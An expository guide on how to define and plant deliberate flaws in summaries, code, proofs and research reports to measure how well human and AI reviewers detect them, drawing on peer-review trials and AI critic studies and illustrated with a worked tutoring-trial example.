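# How to Define a Planted Flaw in Arguments, Analyses and Research Reports

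## What a planted flaw is for, and why it needs a definition

A planted flaw is a deliberate change that makes a piece of work worse by a stated standard. Researchers plant flaws to test how well reviewers notice them. The reviewer may be a person, such as a journal referee, or an AI system that reads a document and lists its problems. Software engineers have long checked their tests in a similar way, by breaking a program slightly and seeing whether any test fails. In the past few years, AI researchers have applied the idea to summaries, experimental designs and whole research papers, where it is much less clear what counts as a flaw.

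A planter edits a finished piece of work (the original) to produce a changed version. The planter also writes a flaw record, which states what the edit changed, where, and why that is a flaw. The reviewer sees the changed version without the record and reports every problem it can find. Someone then compares the reviewer's report with the record. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that the reviewer identified, such as 65% for a reviewer that finds 13 out of 20.

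*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a typical recent design. It gives the AI reviewer four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with errors. Each version with errors has one general error, one in the mathematics, one in the numbers and one in the citations. The errors range from subtle to blatant, and each combination of type and severity occurs once across the three versions. They are spread out because twelve errors in one version would make an unusually bad paper. The clean version measures false alarms, meaning reported flaws that are not flaws. Without it, a reviewer that objected to every sentence would appear to perform very well. "Clean" means only that nobody planted an error, and the paper may still have mistakes of its own.

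### Knowing one answer in advance

Planting mistakes makes it possible to measure how many a checker misses. Published papers already contain plenty of mistakes, but nobody has a full list of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, therefore ran two tests. The first measured the checker's precision, the share of reported problems that are real, by sampling 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake and reviewing all 316 complaints by hand. The second took five papers, each co-written by at least one of the study's own authors, planted 90 mistakes across 15 altered copies, and counted how many the checker flagged.

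People who supervise AI systems have the same problem in a worse form. They would like to give long analyses, many of them AI-written, to an AI reviewer because they cannot check the analyses themselves. AI safety researchers call this scalable oversight, the problem of giving correct feedback on work that is hard for people to evaluate. A planted flaw avoids part of this problem. An overseer can know that paragraph nine is wrong without verifying the whole document if a colleague deliberately put the error there.

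### Misleading summaries and inserted bugs

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) was an early use of the method in AI oversight. The researchers trained a language model to criticise summaries and tested whether its criticisms helped people find faults. Paid reviewers who could see the model's suggestions listed more faults than reviewers who could not, but this result was hard to interpret because the model might have persuaded them to list faults that weren't real.

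To settle it, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write deliberately misleading summaries. The instructions asked for a summary that was clearly wrong but that a reader would take a long time to recognise as wrong. The flaw had to be severe. It could be an inaccuracy that contradicted something hard to find or only implicit in the source text, or the omission of an important detail that a reader would easily overlook. The contractors wrote these summaries from scratch instead of editing existing ones, though the same contractor also wrote an honest summary for comparison. The contractor then wrote the criticism that a good reviewer ought to make, which the paper called the intended critique. Each summary usually had one, and it served as the flaw record.

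Other contractors then reviewed the misleading summaries, some with the help of eight model-written criticisms, and the writer of each flaw judged whether they had found it. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help, each figure give or take about five points. The writers also judged the reviewers' other criticisms and considered nearly the same share valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

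Saunders and colleagues assumed that the intended critiques were valid. This is a mild assumption when a summary contradicts its source, because anyone can check the text. It is a much stronger assumption for omissions, because careful readers can disagree about whether a missing detail was important enough to make a summary misleading, and the only person who judged this was the one who had left the detail out.

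Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, applied the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but they found that the check made the bugs noticeably subtler. They used the resulting data to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews.

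Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. The models also reported more problems that were trivial or did not exist. More important for the method, contractors who rated reviews agreed much more often on whether a review had pointed out the recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. A written flaw record lets raters answer a fairly narrow question about what a review contains instead of a vague one about its quality.

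McAleese and colleagues said they wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no agreed measure of success. They developed it on code partly because evaluation there is "crisp", by which they meant less subjective. Others have since planted flaws in open-ended work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71. The meaning of that score depends on whether all 100 were really errors, which is harder to establish outside code.

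### The test that code and proofs supply

A program normally comes with a test suite, a collection of small routines that run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. This allows a definition with almost no judgement in it. An edit is a flaw if there is some test $t$ such that

$$t(\text{original}) = \text{pass} \quad \text{and} \quad t(\text{changed version}) = \text{fail}.$$

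Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *SWE-smith* to build about 50,000 exercises for AI coding systems. They generated candidate bugs in several ways, ran each program's tests, and kept only the candidates that broke at least one test, which was about half. When they asked a language model to introduce bugs into a function, 56% of the results broke a test, compared with 35% when they asked it to write the function again from a description, without mentioning bugs.

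The 56% figure means that 44% of the edits a model made to break something had no effect that any existing test could detect. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an edit either did no relevant damage or damaged something the tests did not cover. A newly failing test is therefore strong evidence of a flaw, but passing every test does not rule one out.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) studies bugs that a project's own tests miss, so it could not use those tests to confirm them. It also could not assume that every edit those tests missed was a bug, since some edited programs behave identically to the original on every input. The paper therefore used the same definition as before but added tests. A language model wrote new tests for each edited program, and the edit was kept only if, within a fixed number of attempts, one of those tests passed on the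 original and failed on the edited version.

Formal proofs are stricter still. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, and its compiler either accepts a proof or rejects it with an error message. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) started from 39,492 correct proofs and altered them, for instance by replacing a theorem that the proof relied on with a similar one that did not quite fit. Some alterations leave a proof correct, so they kept only the altered proofs that the compiler rejected, about 260,000 in all. They had also tried asking a language model to introduce particular well-known Lean mistakes, but gave this up because the model often did not make the requested mistake and many of the altered proofs still compiled.

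If an edit gets a proof rejected, the proof no longer establishes its theorem, but the theorem is as true as it was before. Similarly, a planted flaw in a report has to damage the support the report gives for its claims, but the claims may still be true.

An essay or a policy analysis cannot be run and tested like code. Even experimental designs, which are about as close to code as research writing gets, cannot always be judged on paper. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to pick the sounder of two machine-learning proposals that differed by a single targeted flaw, and it concedes that some choices could be settled only by carrying out both designs and comparing the results. In code, a test suite shows which planted bugs are real, so the failures can be discarded. Without one, someone has to judge whether each flaw is real, and in the simplest version of the method that person is the planter,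 who already believes that it is. Deliberate bugs in code fail to break a test nearly half the time. There is no obvious reason to expect planted flaws in prose to fail less often, and no test will reveal the ones that do.

### Four edits to a tutoring trial

Suppose researchers test after-school tutoring on 400 pupils. They draw lots to decide who gets tutoring and who has only ordinary lessons, and every pupil sits the same test at the end. The tutored group does better on average, and the researchers end their report by stating that tutoring raised scores. This is the central claim, the one on which the conclusion of the work depends. A planter now makes four edits and enters each one in the flaw record.

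| Original | Changed version | What the edit really is |
|---|---|---|
| "We drew lots to decide which of the 400 pupils received tutoring." | "Teachers chose which of the 400 pupils received tutoring." | A flaw |
| "Tutoring lasted 12 weeks." | "Tutoring lasted 11 weeks." | A harmless change |
| "The trial proves that tutoring raised scores." | "The trial suggests that tutoring raised scores." | An accidental repair |
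| "We compared the mean scores of the two groups." | "We compared the median scores of the two groups." | A debatable change |

Drawing lots leaves no systematic difference between the groups before the tutoring starts, so a later gap in scores is evidence about tutoring. If teachers choose, they may pick the pupils who are keenest or whose parents ask for tutoring, and those pupils might have done better anyway. The changed report still contains the conclusion that tutoring raised scores, but the evidence no longer supports it. The flaw requires both the lost support and the unchanged conclusion. If the planter had also softened the conclusion to "tutored pupils scored higher", the report would be less useful but not flawed.

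Changing the programme's length from 12 weeks to 11 leaves every conclusion as well supported as before, because the length appears only once in the report and no claim depends on it. A reviewer who has only the report could not notice the change. Someone with the trial's records could show that 11 is false and would call it an error. Whether the change counts as a flaw depends on the standard, which might be support for the conclusion, agreement with the records, compliance with a reporting checklist or something else.

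"Suggests" describes the evidence better than the original wording did, because one trial with 400 pupils does not prove that tutoring works. The planter may have thought that a conclusion weaker than the result would mislead readers, but the edit removed a weakness, so a reviewer should say nothing about it.

It is harder to say whether using the median is a flaw. A few extreme scores can shift the mean a lot but barely move the median, which is a good reason to prefer the median. But if tutoring helped only the weakest quarter of the pupils, and they remained below the middle of the group, the median would not change. Competent statisticians could defend either choice for this report, so a reviewer who objected to the median would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

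A reviewer that reads the changed version and objects only to the teachers choosing the pupils is credited with one of the four recorded flaws, a detection rate of 25%, even though it missed nothing plainly wrong. The problem is in the record, whose validity rate (the share of planted flaws that prove real when checked) is only 25%, or 50% for readers who prefer the mean to the median. A fussier reviewer that also objected to the word "suggests" and to the median would score 75%.

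## Choosing the standard that makes a change a flaw

Each of the four edits to the tutoring report is a flaw by one standard and acceptable by another. A planter who chooses a standard only after editing can therefore justify calling almost any change a flaw. There are at least seven possible standards, which differ mainly in what someone has to know to apply them. Under each one, some real flaws pass and some harmless edits count as flaws.

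### Records, contradictions and written rules

Under the most literal standard, a statement is a flaw if it disagrees with the data, records or documents that the work describes. OpenAI's contractors used this standard when they wrote summaries that contradicted the original texts. Applying it requires access to the source and some reason to trust it, and it misses bad reasoning from correct facts. For example, if teachers chose the pupils in the tutoring trial, and the researchers said so but still concluded that tutoring raised scores, their report would match the records in every detail even though its conclusion didn't follow. Under this standard, discrepancies too small to matter also count as flaws, and so do edits that happen to correct a mistake in the source.

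If the standard is contradiction within the text, a reader can check for flaws without an outside source. For example, a report might mention 400 pupils when its table of results adds up to 380. But if a planter changes a fact everywhere it appears, the text stays consistent and this standard misses the error. A report can also fail this standard without being wrong, since 20 pupils may have moved away before the final test. Contradictions can also be hard to find, though they are easy to prove once found. A research summary on an NHS website mentions an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

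A planter can also break a written rule of method, such as the rule that a trial should assign people to groups at random. The planter has to know the rule and be sure that it applies. Rules make it easy to explain why an edit is a flaw, but many are hard to apply without judgement. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, expects its review authors to judge whether missing data have biased a trial's result. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* collects vague instructions for this task. One refers to missing data "balanced in numbers across intervention groups" but gives no figure for what counts as balanced. If 12 tutored pupils and 20 untutored pupils missed the final test, two planters could disagree about whether the missing data were balanced.

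Even a precise rule covers only the faults its writers foresaw. It can also prohibit a sensible exception. For example, researchers who abandon their planned analysis because they discover a mistake in it break the rule that they should follow their plan, even though the change improves their paper.

### Support, quality, decisions and expert opinion

Under the loss-of-support standard, an edit is a flaw if the changed version gives less reason to believe one of its claims than the original did. The planter has to know which claim the edit affects, and enough about the subject to tell what strengthens or weakens that claim. For example, someone who has never considered that teachers might favour keen pupils will not see why it matters who chose the pupils.

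Some real defects have no bearing on any conclusion, and this standard misses them. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, list missing ethics approval as a major flaw, and one that most journals may consider fatal. A trial without approval can still produce perfectly good evidence. Taken literally, the standard also counts losses that nobody should care about. The margin of error in a comparison like the tutoring trial's shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pupils. Cutting the trial from 400 pupils to 100 would double the margin, which is serious. Cutting it to 399 would multiply the margin by

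$$\sqrt{400/399} \approx 1.001,$$

which is a loss of support only in the sense that the number is above one. Anyone who uses this standard needs a threshold.

Another possible standard is whether the changed version is worse than the original. The judge needs both versions and a way to weigh their merits, but the reviewer normally sees only one version. A trial with 300 pupils is worse than an otherwise identical trial with 400, but 300 may be enough, and a reviewer who sees only the smaller trial has nothing to object to. An overall comparison can also hide a flaw. If a planter removes the random assignment and tidies up a muddled account of the methods in the same edit, some judges may prefer the changed version.

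Editors and officials may care only about flaws that would change what somebody concludes or does. The planter then has to know who is deciding and how much evidence they want. If a head teacher has already decided to pay for tutoring regardless of the report, no edit to the report could be a flaw by this standard. A change can also affect decisions without making the study worse. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals reviewed two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication, although the study design was the same in both.

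The remaining candidate is expert judgment, which requires suitable experts, a clear question to put to them and some way of handling disagreement. Experts can notice things that no rule covers. But Emerson's reviewers also reported more errors in the version that reported no difference, and they gave the positive version higher marks for methods that were the same in both. Experts can evidently judge sound work more harshly because its result is disappointing. They also overlook flaws, and if their verdict is the standard, an AI reviewer that spots a flaw they all missed will be marked as raising a false alarm. This makes the standard poorly suited to testing a system that might be better than they are. Showing the experts the flaw record helps, because they no longer have to find the edit before they can judge it.

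### The four edits under each standard

The table applies all seven standards to the tutoring trial. It assumes that the trial's records confirm the original wording (lots, 12 weeks, means) and that the report mentions each of these facts only once. The decision-maker is a head teacher who will pay for tutoring only if a trial proves that it works.

| Standard | Teachers chose the pupils | 11 weeks, not 12 | "Suggests", not "proves" | Median, not mean |
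|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the records | Flaw | Flaw | Not a flaw | Flaw |
| Contradiction within the text | Not a flaw | Not a flaw | Not a flaw | Not a flaw |
| Breach of a written rule | Flaw | Not a flaw | Not a flaw | Flaw only if the trial's plan specified the mean |
| Loss of support for the conclusion | Flaw | Not a flaw | Not a flaw | Disputed |
| Worse than the original | Flaw | Flaw only if the judge knows that 12 is right | Not a flaw | Disputed |
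| Changed decision | Flaw | Not a flaw | Flaw | Depends on which pupils the head wants to help |
| Verdict of experts | Flaw | Not a flaw | Not a flaw | Experts split |

The same four edits have a validity rate of 25% or 50% if a flaw must weaken support for the conclusion, 75% if it must contradict the records, and zero if it must contradict something else in the text. A validity rate therefore means little unless the study also names its standard.

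The median edit looks worst when judged against the trial's records. Statisticians could defend comparing medians, but nobody compared medians in this trial. The planter changed only the description of the analysis, so the new sentence is false.

"Suggests" counts as a flaw only because the head teacher wants proof. The original wording would have won the funding by overstating the evidence.

### Medical papers with deliberate errors

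The oldest large experiments with planted flaws in research papers come from medical journals and relied mainly on breaches of accepted research method. In 1998 Baxt and colleagues tested 203 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with an invented manuscript containing major and minor errors, as KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, recounts. There was no original paper and there were no patients, so the errors had to be wrong in themselves, not by comparison with a source or an unedited version. According to Lippert, Callaham and Lo (2011), in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

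Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) published a similar test in the same year but started from a real paper that the journal had accepted. They added eight areas of weakness to its method, analysis and interpretation, then tested whether reviewers did better if they had to sign their reports or did not know who had written the paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of reviewers as 420. Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, later wrote that nobody had spotted more than five of the eight errors.

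The journal then ran a larger trial to see whether training helped. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put 14 errors into each, nine major and five minor. The papers covered ways of organising medical work, such as keeping records, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers were part of a study. One group attended a day of training, a second received a package to work through at home, and a third had no training.

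*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a follow-up analysis, reports that reviewers identified an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They most often caught biased randomisation, which is similar to letting teachers choose the pupils. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were especially poor at noticing errors in the context of the study.

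These numbers underestimate the reviewers' abilities, because a reviewer can stop reading once a paper is beyond saving. Trisha Greenhalgh, who unknowingly took part in the test with eight errors, described her review in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had named three fatal flaws, said that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. Her score could not have been higher than three out of eight. Del Mar and Hoffmann advise reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to describe it, say that they did not review the rest, and stop. A reviewer who followed this advice on one of the BMJ papers might report only the biased randomisation and score one out of nine.

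Stopping early cannot be the main explanation, though, because in the 2008 analysis the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the least reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. Many reviewers apparently reached the right decision on part of the evidence. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation for papers this bad, and between 76% and 92% of each group recommended it for the second paper, although the average reviewer had missed about two-thirds of the major errors. These reviewers did well by a standard based on decisions but badly by one that counts broken rules.

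Training raised the number of planted errors that reviewers found, at least for a while. On the second paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who had attended the training day and 3.14 for those who had studied at home. By the third paper, the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores. A later Cochrane review also concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. The training had covered methods for appraising randomised trials, which are close to the rules that the planted errors broke. Reviewers may therefore have learned what to look for without becoming better at noticing faults in general, and a test that uses only common types of error can't distinguish between these two effects.

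As with OpenAI's inserted bugs, raters in the BMJ trial agreed more about recorded errors than about quality. Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review identified, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between pairs of editors who rated the overall quality of the same reviews was 0.65. The two measures are only loosely related, so a count of errors leaves out much of what editors value in a review. Lippert and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.53 between editors' ratings of reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and those reviewers' ability to find deliberate errors.

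High agreement between the counters doesn't show whether the errors were real. Nick Black, a professor of health services research and one of the study's authors, created the test papers, and the article reports no separate validity rate for the 14 errors in each. The risk that a planted error isn't a real one is smaller here than in an essay, because anyone trained in clinical trials will recognise biased randomisation as a fault. The risk is greater for errors near the line between major and minor.

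### Major and minor errors

Del Mar and Hoffmann describe major flaws as those that authors must resolve before a journal can consider publication, and minor flaws as suggestions that authors may ignore. Clumsy writing, referencing errors and unclear tables are minor. Conclusions that the data do not support are major, and so are methods described too vaguely to repeat. A fatal flaw is one that no revision could fix, though Del Mar and Hoffmann admit that this category is quite subjective and varies between journals, editors and reviewers.

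This is a decision standard, and it classifies errors differently from a standard based on loss of support. A journal treats missing ethics approval as a major error, though the findings remain just as believable. It treats an error in a reference as minor, but if the central claim depends on that one source and the reference leads to a paper that found the opposite, the claim loses its support. A test of whether a reviewer can protect readers from false conclusions should grade planted flaws by their effect on the central claim. If the test is meant to show whether an AI system could stand in for a journal referee, there is better reason to grade them as a journal would.

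Grading errors as major or minor affects the score. Reviewers in the BMJ trial found on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing. That is 17% to 22%, well below the share of major errors they found. Schroter and colleagues based their main result on major errors alone and reported that including the minor ones made no difference to it. They were comparing groups of reviewers who all faced the same mix of errors. But when a study reports a single detection rate, its planter can lower that rate by adding minor errors that a sensible reviewer would not bother to mention.

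A later trial shows how much the rule-based standard can differ from a judgement of whether a study is sound. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, prepared five papers to teach research methods to 78 trainee neurologists in the United States. They planted ten errors in each paper by breaking the reporting guideline for its type, such as CONSORT for randomised trials or PRISMA for systematic reviews. These guidelines are checklists of what a paper should include.

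Checklists like these are convenient for planters because the relevant item supplies both the edit and the reason it is a flaw. But they mostly cover what authors should disclose, and a researcher can do something properly and forget to mention it. Del Mar and Hoffmann warn that failing to meet a reporting item is not necessarily a major flaw, since authors can often supply the missing information when they revise. If a planter deletes the sentence explaining how the researchers drew lots, the tutoring report breaks the guideline, but the assignment may still have been random. Conversely, if the report states that teachers chose the pupils, it has disclosed how the groups were formed, but its conclusion still doesn't follow.

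Wong and colleagues were interested in education, so they measured the trainees' knowledge, confidence and review quality, but did not report how many of the errors the trainees found. Mentoring made no significant difference to knowledge or review quality, and average test scores fell from 66% to 55% during the study. The trial is useful as a method for making errors, but it doesn't show how many of them a careful reader would notice or consider serious.

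### A working definition

Loss of support comes closest to what people usually want from a reviewer, but it needs a threshold, a named claim and some guarantee that the reviewer could have seen the problem. The following definition is a synthesis that adds them:

An edit is a planted flaw if it weakens the work's support for a named claim, a reviewer can see this from the material provided, and no reasonable reading of the edited version restores the support. Whether an edit meets these conditions depends on the chosen standard and a stated body of background knowledge.

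The standard defines what counts as support and how much of it an edit has to remove. For the tutoring report, a planter could require that the edit introduce a plausible rival explanation for the higher scores, one that the original ruled out. Letting teachers choose the pupils meets this standard, but the planter would drop the median edit from the record because comparing medians introduces no such explanation. A planter who instead required every trial to follow its published plan might keep it. People can still argue about which standard is better, but they can do so before anyone scores a reviewer.

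The definition has several parts, and each one excludes something that the others would let in.

Whether the teachers' choice is a flaw depends on which claim is named. It undermines the claim that tutoring raised scores, but not the weaker claim that tutored pupils scored higher. Naming the claim also lets planters test for defects unrelated to the main result. For example, deleting the ethics approval can count as a flaw if the claim is that the researchers conducted the trial properly.

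Whether a sentence weakens an argument can depend on what the reader already knows. Suppose everyone knows that teachers in this district always fill places by taking alternate names from the register. Then "teachers chose" describes something close to a lottery, and the phrase barely weakens the conclusion. A reader who didn't know this would be right to object. Unless the flaw record specifies what the reviewer should know, both readers can claim to be correct.

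If the definition included no standard, removing one pupil from the trial would be a planted flaw, since 399 pupils support the conclusion very slightly less well than 400. Deleting the least important of ten references would also be a planted flaw.

If an edit did not have to lower support to count as a flaw, misspelling "tutoring" in the title would qualify, because the reviewer can see it and no reading makes it correct. The change from 12 weeks to 11 would also qualify if the reviewer had the trial's records.

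The reviewer must be able to see the problem, so an edit doesn't qualify if the problem is visible only with information the reviewer lacks. Suppose the report originally said "every pupil sat the county test" and the planter changes this to "every pupil sat Form B". The planter knows from the school's files that the tutors had used Form B for practice. The tutored pupils had therefore already seen the questions, and the conclusion has lost much of its support. A reviewer that has only the report sees the name of a test. Counting its silence as a miss would measure only whether it had access to the school's files.

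Planters should therefore state exactly what the reviewer receives, including whether it can search for other documents. Some reviewers in the BMJ trial looked up the papers and found that they came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder for errors.

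The clause about reasonable readings deals with ambiguity. If the planter changes "every pupil sat the same test at the end" to "every pupil sat a test at the end", a suspicious reader could suppose that the two groups sat different tests, which would make the comparison worthless. Most readers would assume the test was the same. A reviewer might sensibly ask the researchers to clarify this, but a reviewer who doesn't ask has not missed a flaw.

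## Writing an edit that damages a central claim

To weaken the support for a claim, a planter first has to know what that support is. The support is obvious in a page about tutoring, but a research paper may make a dozen claims, some of which depend on a table many pages away. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) developed an unusually explicit procedure for identifying it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, they describe planting flaws in papers on AI and language processing to see whether programs that write peer reviews would react.

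### Mapping what supports each claim

Dycke and Gurevych divide the logic of an empirical paper into four layers. The method produces results, the researchers draw conclusions from the results, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is what the paper claims to add to knowledge. A paper is sound only if all its findings are. Write $C(f)$ for the conclusions behind a finding $f$, and $R(c)$ for the results behind a conclusion $c$. Then

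$$f \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every } c \in C(f) \text{ is sound and } C(f) \text{ jointly supports } f,$$

$$c \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every } r \in R(c) \text{ is sound and } R(c) \text{ jointly supports } c.$$

A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

The word "jointly" matters because a single conclusion may not be enough to support a finding. In the tutoring trial, the finding that tutoring raised scores needs two conclusions: the tutored pupils did better on the test, and the two groups were alike beforehand. A paper can also be unsound when its conclusions are good but the finding goes beyond what they support, which is the common fault of overclaiming.

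Real papers often contain more evidence than a finding needs, whereas Dycke and Gurevych assume that every conclusion and result in the map is necessary, so that damaging any of them damages the finding. If the tutoring researchers had run a second trial in another town with the same outcome, a planter could ruin the first trial and the finding would still be reasonably well supported. The planter should therefore ask how much of the claim would survive without each piece of support. If most of it would, the planter has to damage the other support too or choose a different claim.

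A person can draw this map by hand, but Dycke and Gurevych had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do it in about five minutes per paper. The model identified the paper's goal, listed its claimed contributions, kept the empirical ones, and linked each to its conclusions and results. It found an average of 3.7 findings per paper. Three postgraduate researchers checked 139 of the extracted items against the papers and found 77% factually accurate. In 12% of cases the model had pointed to the wrong passage, so Dycke and Gurevych revised their instructions to make it cite specific text. They thought 77% was good enough for an intermediate step. That seems generous, because if the model links a conclusion to the wrong result, a planter who changes that result may not damage the conclusion.

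### Choosing a claim and deciding on the flaw

Dycke and Gurevych ranked each paper's findings by relevance to its goal and targeted the most relevant one. If an automated check rejected the changed version, they tried the next finding. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models list the major claims in 623 machine-learning papers and plant one error against each claim. The claims had to be falsifiable, which makes sense because a claim that no evidence could count against has no support for an error to damage.

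Another method starts from the text instead of the claims. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a program scanned papers for equations, theorems and paragraphs that argued or reported something, and marked which kinds of error each could contain. A language model then picked some of these passages and wrote the errors. This method is convenient, but it doesn't ensure that an important claim depends on the chosen passage. The study needed a later check to remove edits that looked like typos, for instance because the paper never used the altered value again.

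It helps to decide what the flaw is before editing the prose. In Dycke and Gurevych's procedure, the model first alters the map so that one piece of support fails, and only then edits the paper to match. They separated reasoning from rewriting because this produced more varied flaws. Xi and colleagues found that models asked simply to introduce errors sometimes produced superficial or stylistic ones, so they had to change their instructions to demand a core conceptual flaw. A human planter can avoid this by first completing a sentence such as "the report will still claim that tutoring raised scores, but its evidence will show only that tutored pupils scored higher". If the sentence is hard to complete, the planter probably doesn't have a flaw yet.

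A domain expert makes this decision in *SciReview*, a benchmark of AI reviewers on expert-written research texts. The expert plants a few natural-looking conceptual errors with serious consequences. The rules exclude unsupported falsehoods, as well as trivial mistakes that a reviewer could settle by looking something up.

### Three places to break the support

Dycke and Gurevych made up to three flawed versions of each paper, each with the break in a different layer.

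To damage a finding, they had a model rewrite it to go beyond what the conclusions support. The model turned correlations into causes, reversed the direction of causal claims, and removed the conditions under which a finding held. One paper had reported that its system, Spoken-LLM, outperformed text-only systems and earlier speech models. In the changed version it "outperforms all existing models", although the experiments are unchanged and don't cover all existing models.

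The model damaged a conclusion by adding a plausible result that the paper didn't report. One paper found that a training method raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5%. The edited conclusion also includes "an even greater improvement of 7%", for which the paper has no experiment.

The model damaged a result by reversing or weakening it while leaving the conclusion unchanged. A paper on whether ChatGPT can assess personalities reported a consistency score of 0.907 for ChatGPT, and the edit lowered it to 0.807. This example is the least convincing of the three because 0.807 may still be high enough for the paper's purposes. Weakening a number damages a conclusion only if the new value is too low to support it, and the planter should be able to state that threshold.

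None of these edits changes the method. Dycke and Gurevych point out that judging a method takes outside knowledge, whereas a reviewer can check mostly from the paper itself whether results support conclusions and conclusions support findings. Leaving the method unchanged makes the test fairer, but it excludes some of the most serious flaws in research, such as letting teachers choose the pupils, or biased randomisation, the planted error that the BMJ's reviewers caught most often.

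The edits had to meet four requirements. Each edit had to be relevant, meaning that it directly harmed the paper's soundness. It had to be minimal, changing nothing else about the paper, because if it also made the paragraph clumsier, a harsher review might be a reaction to the writing. It had to be plausible, so that the paper stayed fluent, coherent and on topic. The edits as a set had to be diverse, because a hundred versions of the same overclaim would test only one skill.

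A rule that works on one paper can fail these demands on another. Reversing cause and effect in a survey can produce a believable mistake. In the tutoring trial, it would produce the claim that high scores in the final test caused pupils to win places in an earlier lottery, an error any reviewer could spot with little thought.

### Carrying the consequences through the text

An important number or statement usually appears in several places. If the planter changes 0.907 in a table but not in the abstract, the reviewer can find the flaw by comparing two numbers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* counts a contradiction between the abstract and the body as blatant, the most obvious of its three levels. The planter therefore has to change every passage that repeats the altered statement, so even a minimal edit may touch several pages. Dycke and Gurevych's flawed versions contained an average of 2.6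 edits each, about 86% of them in the running text and the rest in tables and figure captions. The researchers left the figures themselves unchanged, which was acceptable because the reviewers in their test read only text. A reviewer that could see the graphs might have noticed a mismatch.

The planter should update every passage that repeats the altered statement but leave the conclusion that depended on it unchanged, because softening the conclusion to match would undo the flaw.

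Xi and colleagues give a full example, which also shows how such an edit can go wrong. The original paper asks whether dishonest reviewers at a conference could get themselves assigned to one another's papers by bidding for them. The conference scores each pair of reviewer and paper using the similarity $T$ between the paper and the reviewer's own work. The score is $\tfrac{1}{2}T$ without a bid and $T$ with one, so a bid doubles it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as planter, changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. At 0.52, the average similarity in one of the paper's datasets, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the edited one.

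The planter left in place the paper's main claim that undetected cheats could win assignments to as many as 30% of the papers they were after. According to the planter, the weaker bids would make cheating far less effective than that. A fresh copy of the model then listed five more passages that the new formula cast doubt on, so that a reviewer could get credit for objecting to any of them.

The explanation is a prediction, and the example includes no experiment with the new formula to test it. A bid still raises an average score by 38%, and a reviewer can't tell from the text whether that is enough to win 30% of the papers. The new formula certainly differs from what the researchers did, but the loss of support isn't visible in the way the working definition requires. Making a bid add nothing would be a safer edit, because then nobody could cheat by bidding, and a reader could see this without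 running an experiment. It would also be easier to find. Planters often have to choose between a subtle edit and one that is clearly a flaw, and a subtle edit is of little use if no one can establish that it is a flaw.

Even so, when human checkers examined Xi and colleagues' planted errors, they accepted 53 of 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 from GPT-5. Most of the rejected ones restated an assumption or highlighted a limitation that the paper already had.

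### The flaw record

The planter should write the record while deciding on the flaw, for the same reason that the standard has to come before the edit. Xi and colleagues' planters recorded the exact original text, the changed text and an explanation, and *Tampered ML* keeps the research context as well. A fuller record for the tutoring trial might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim damaged | Tutoring raised scores |
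| Original text | "We drew lots to decide which of the 400 pupils received tutoring." |
| Changed text | "Teachers chose which of the 400 pupils received tutoring." |
| Matching changes | "Randomised" removed from the title and abstract |
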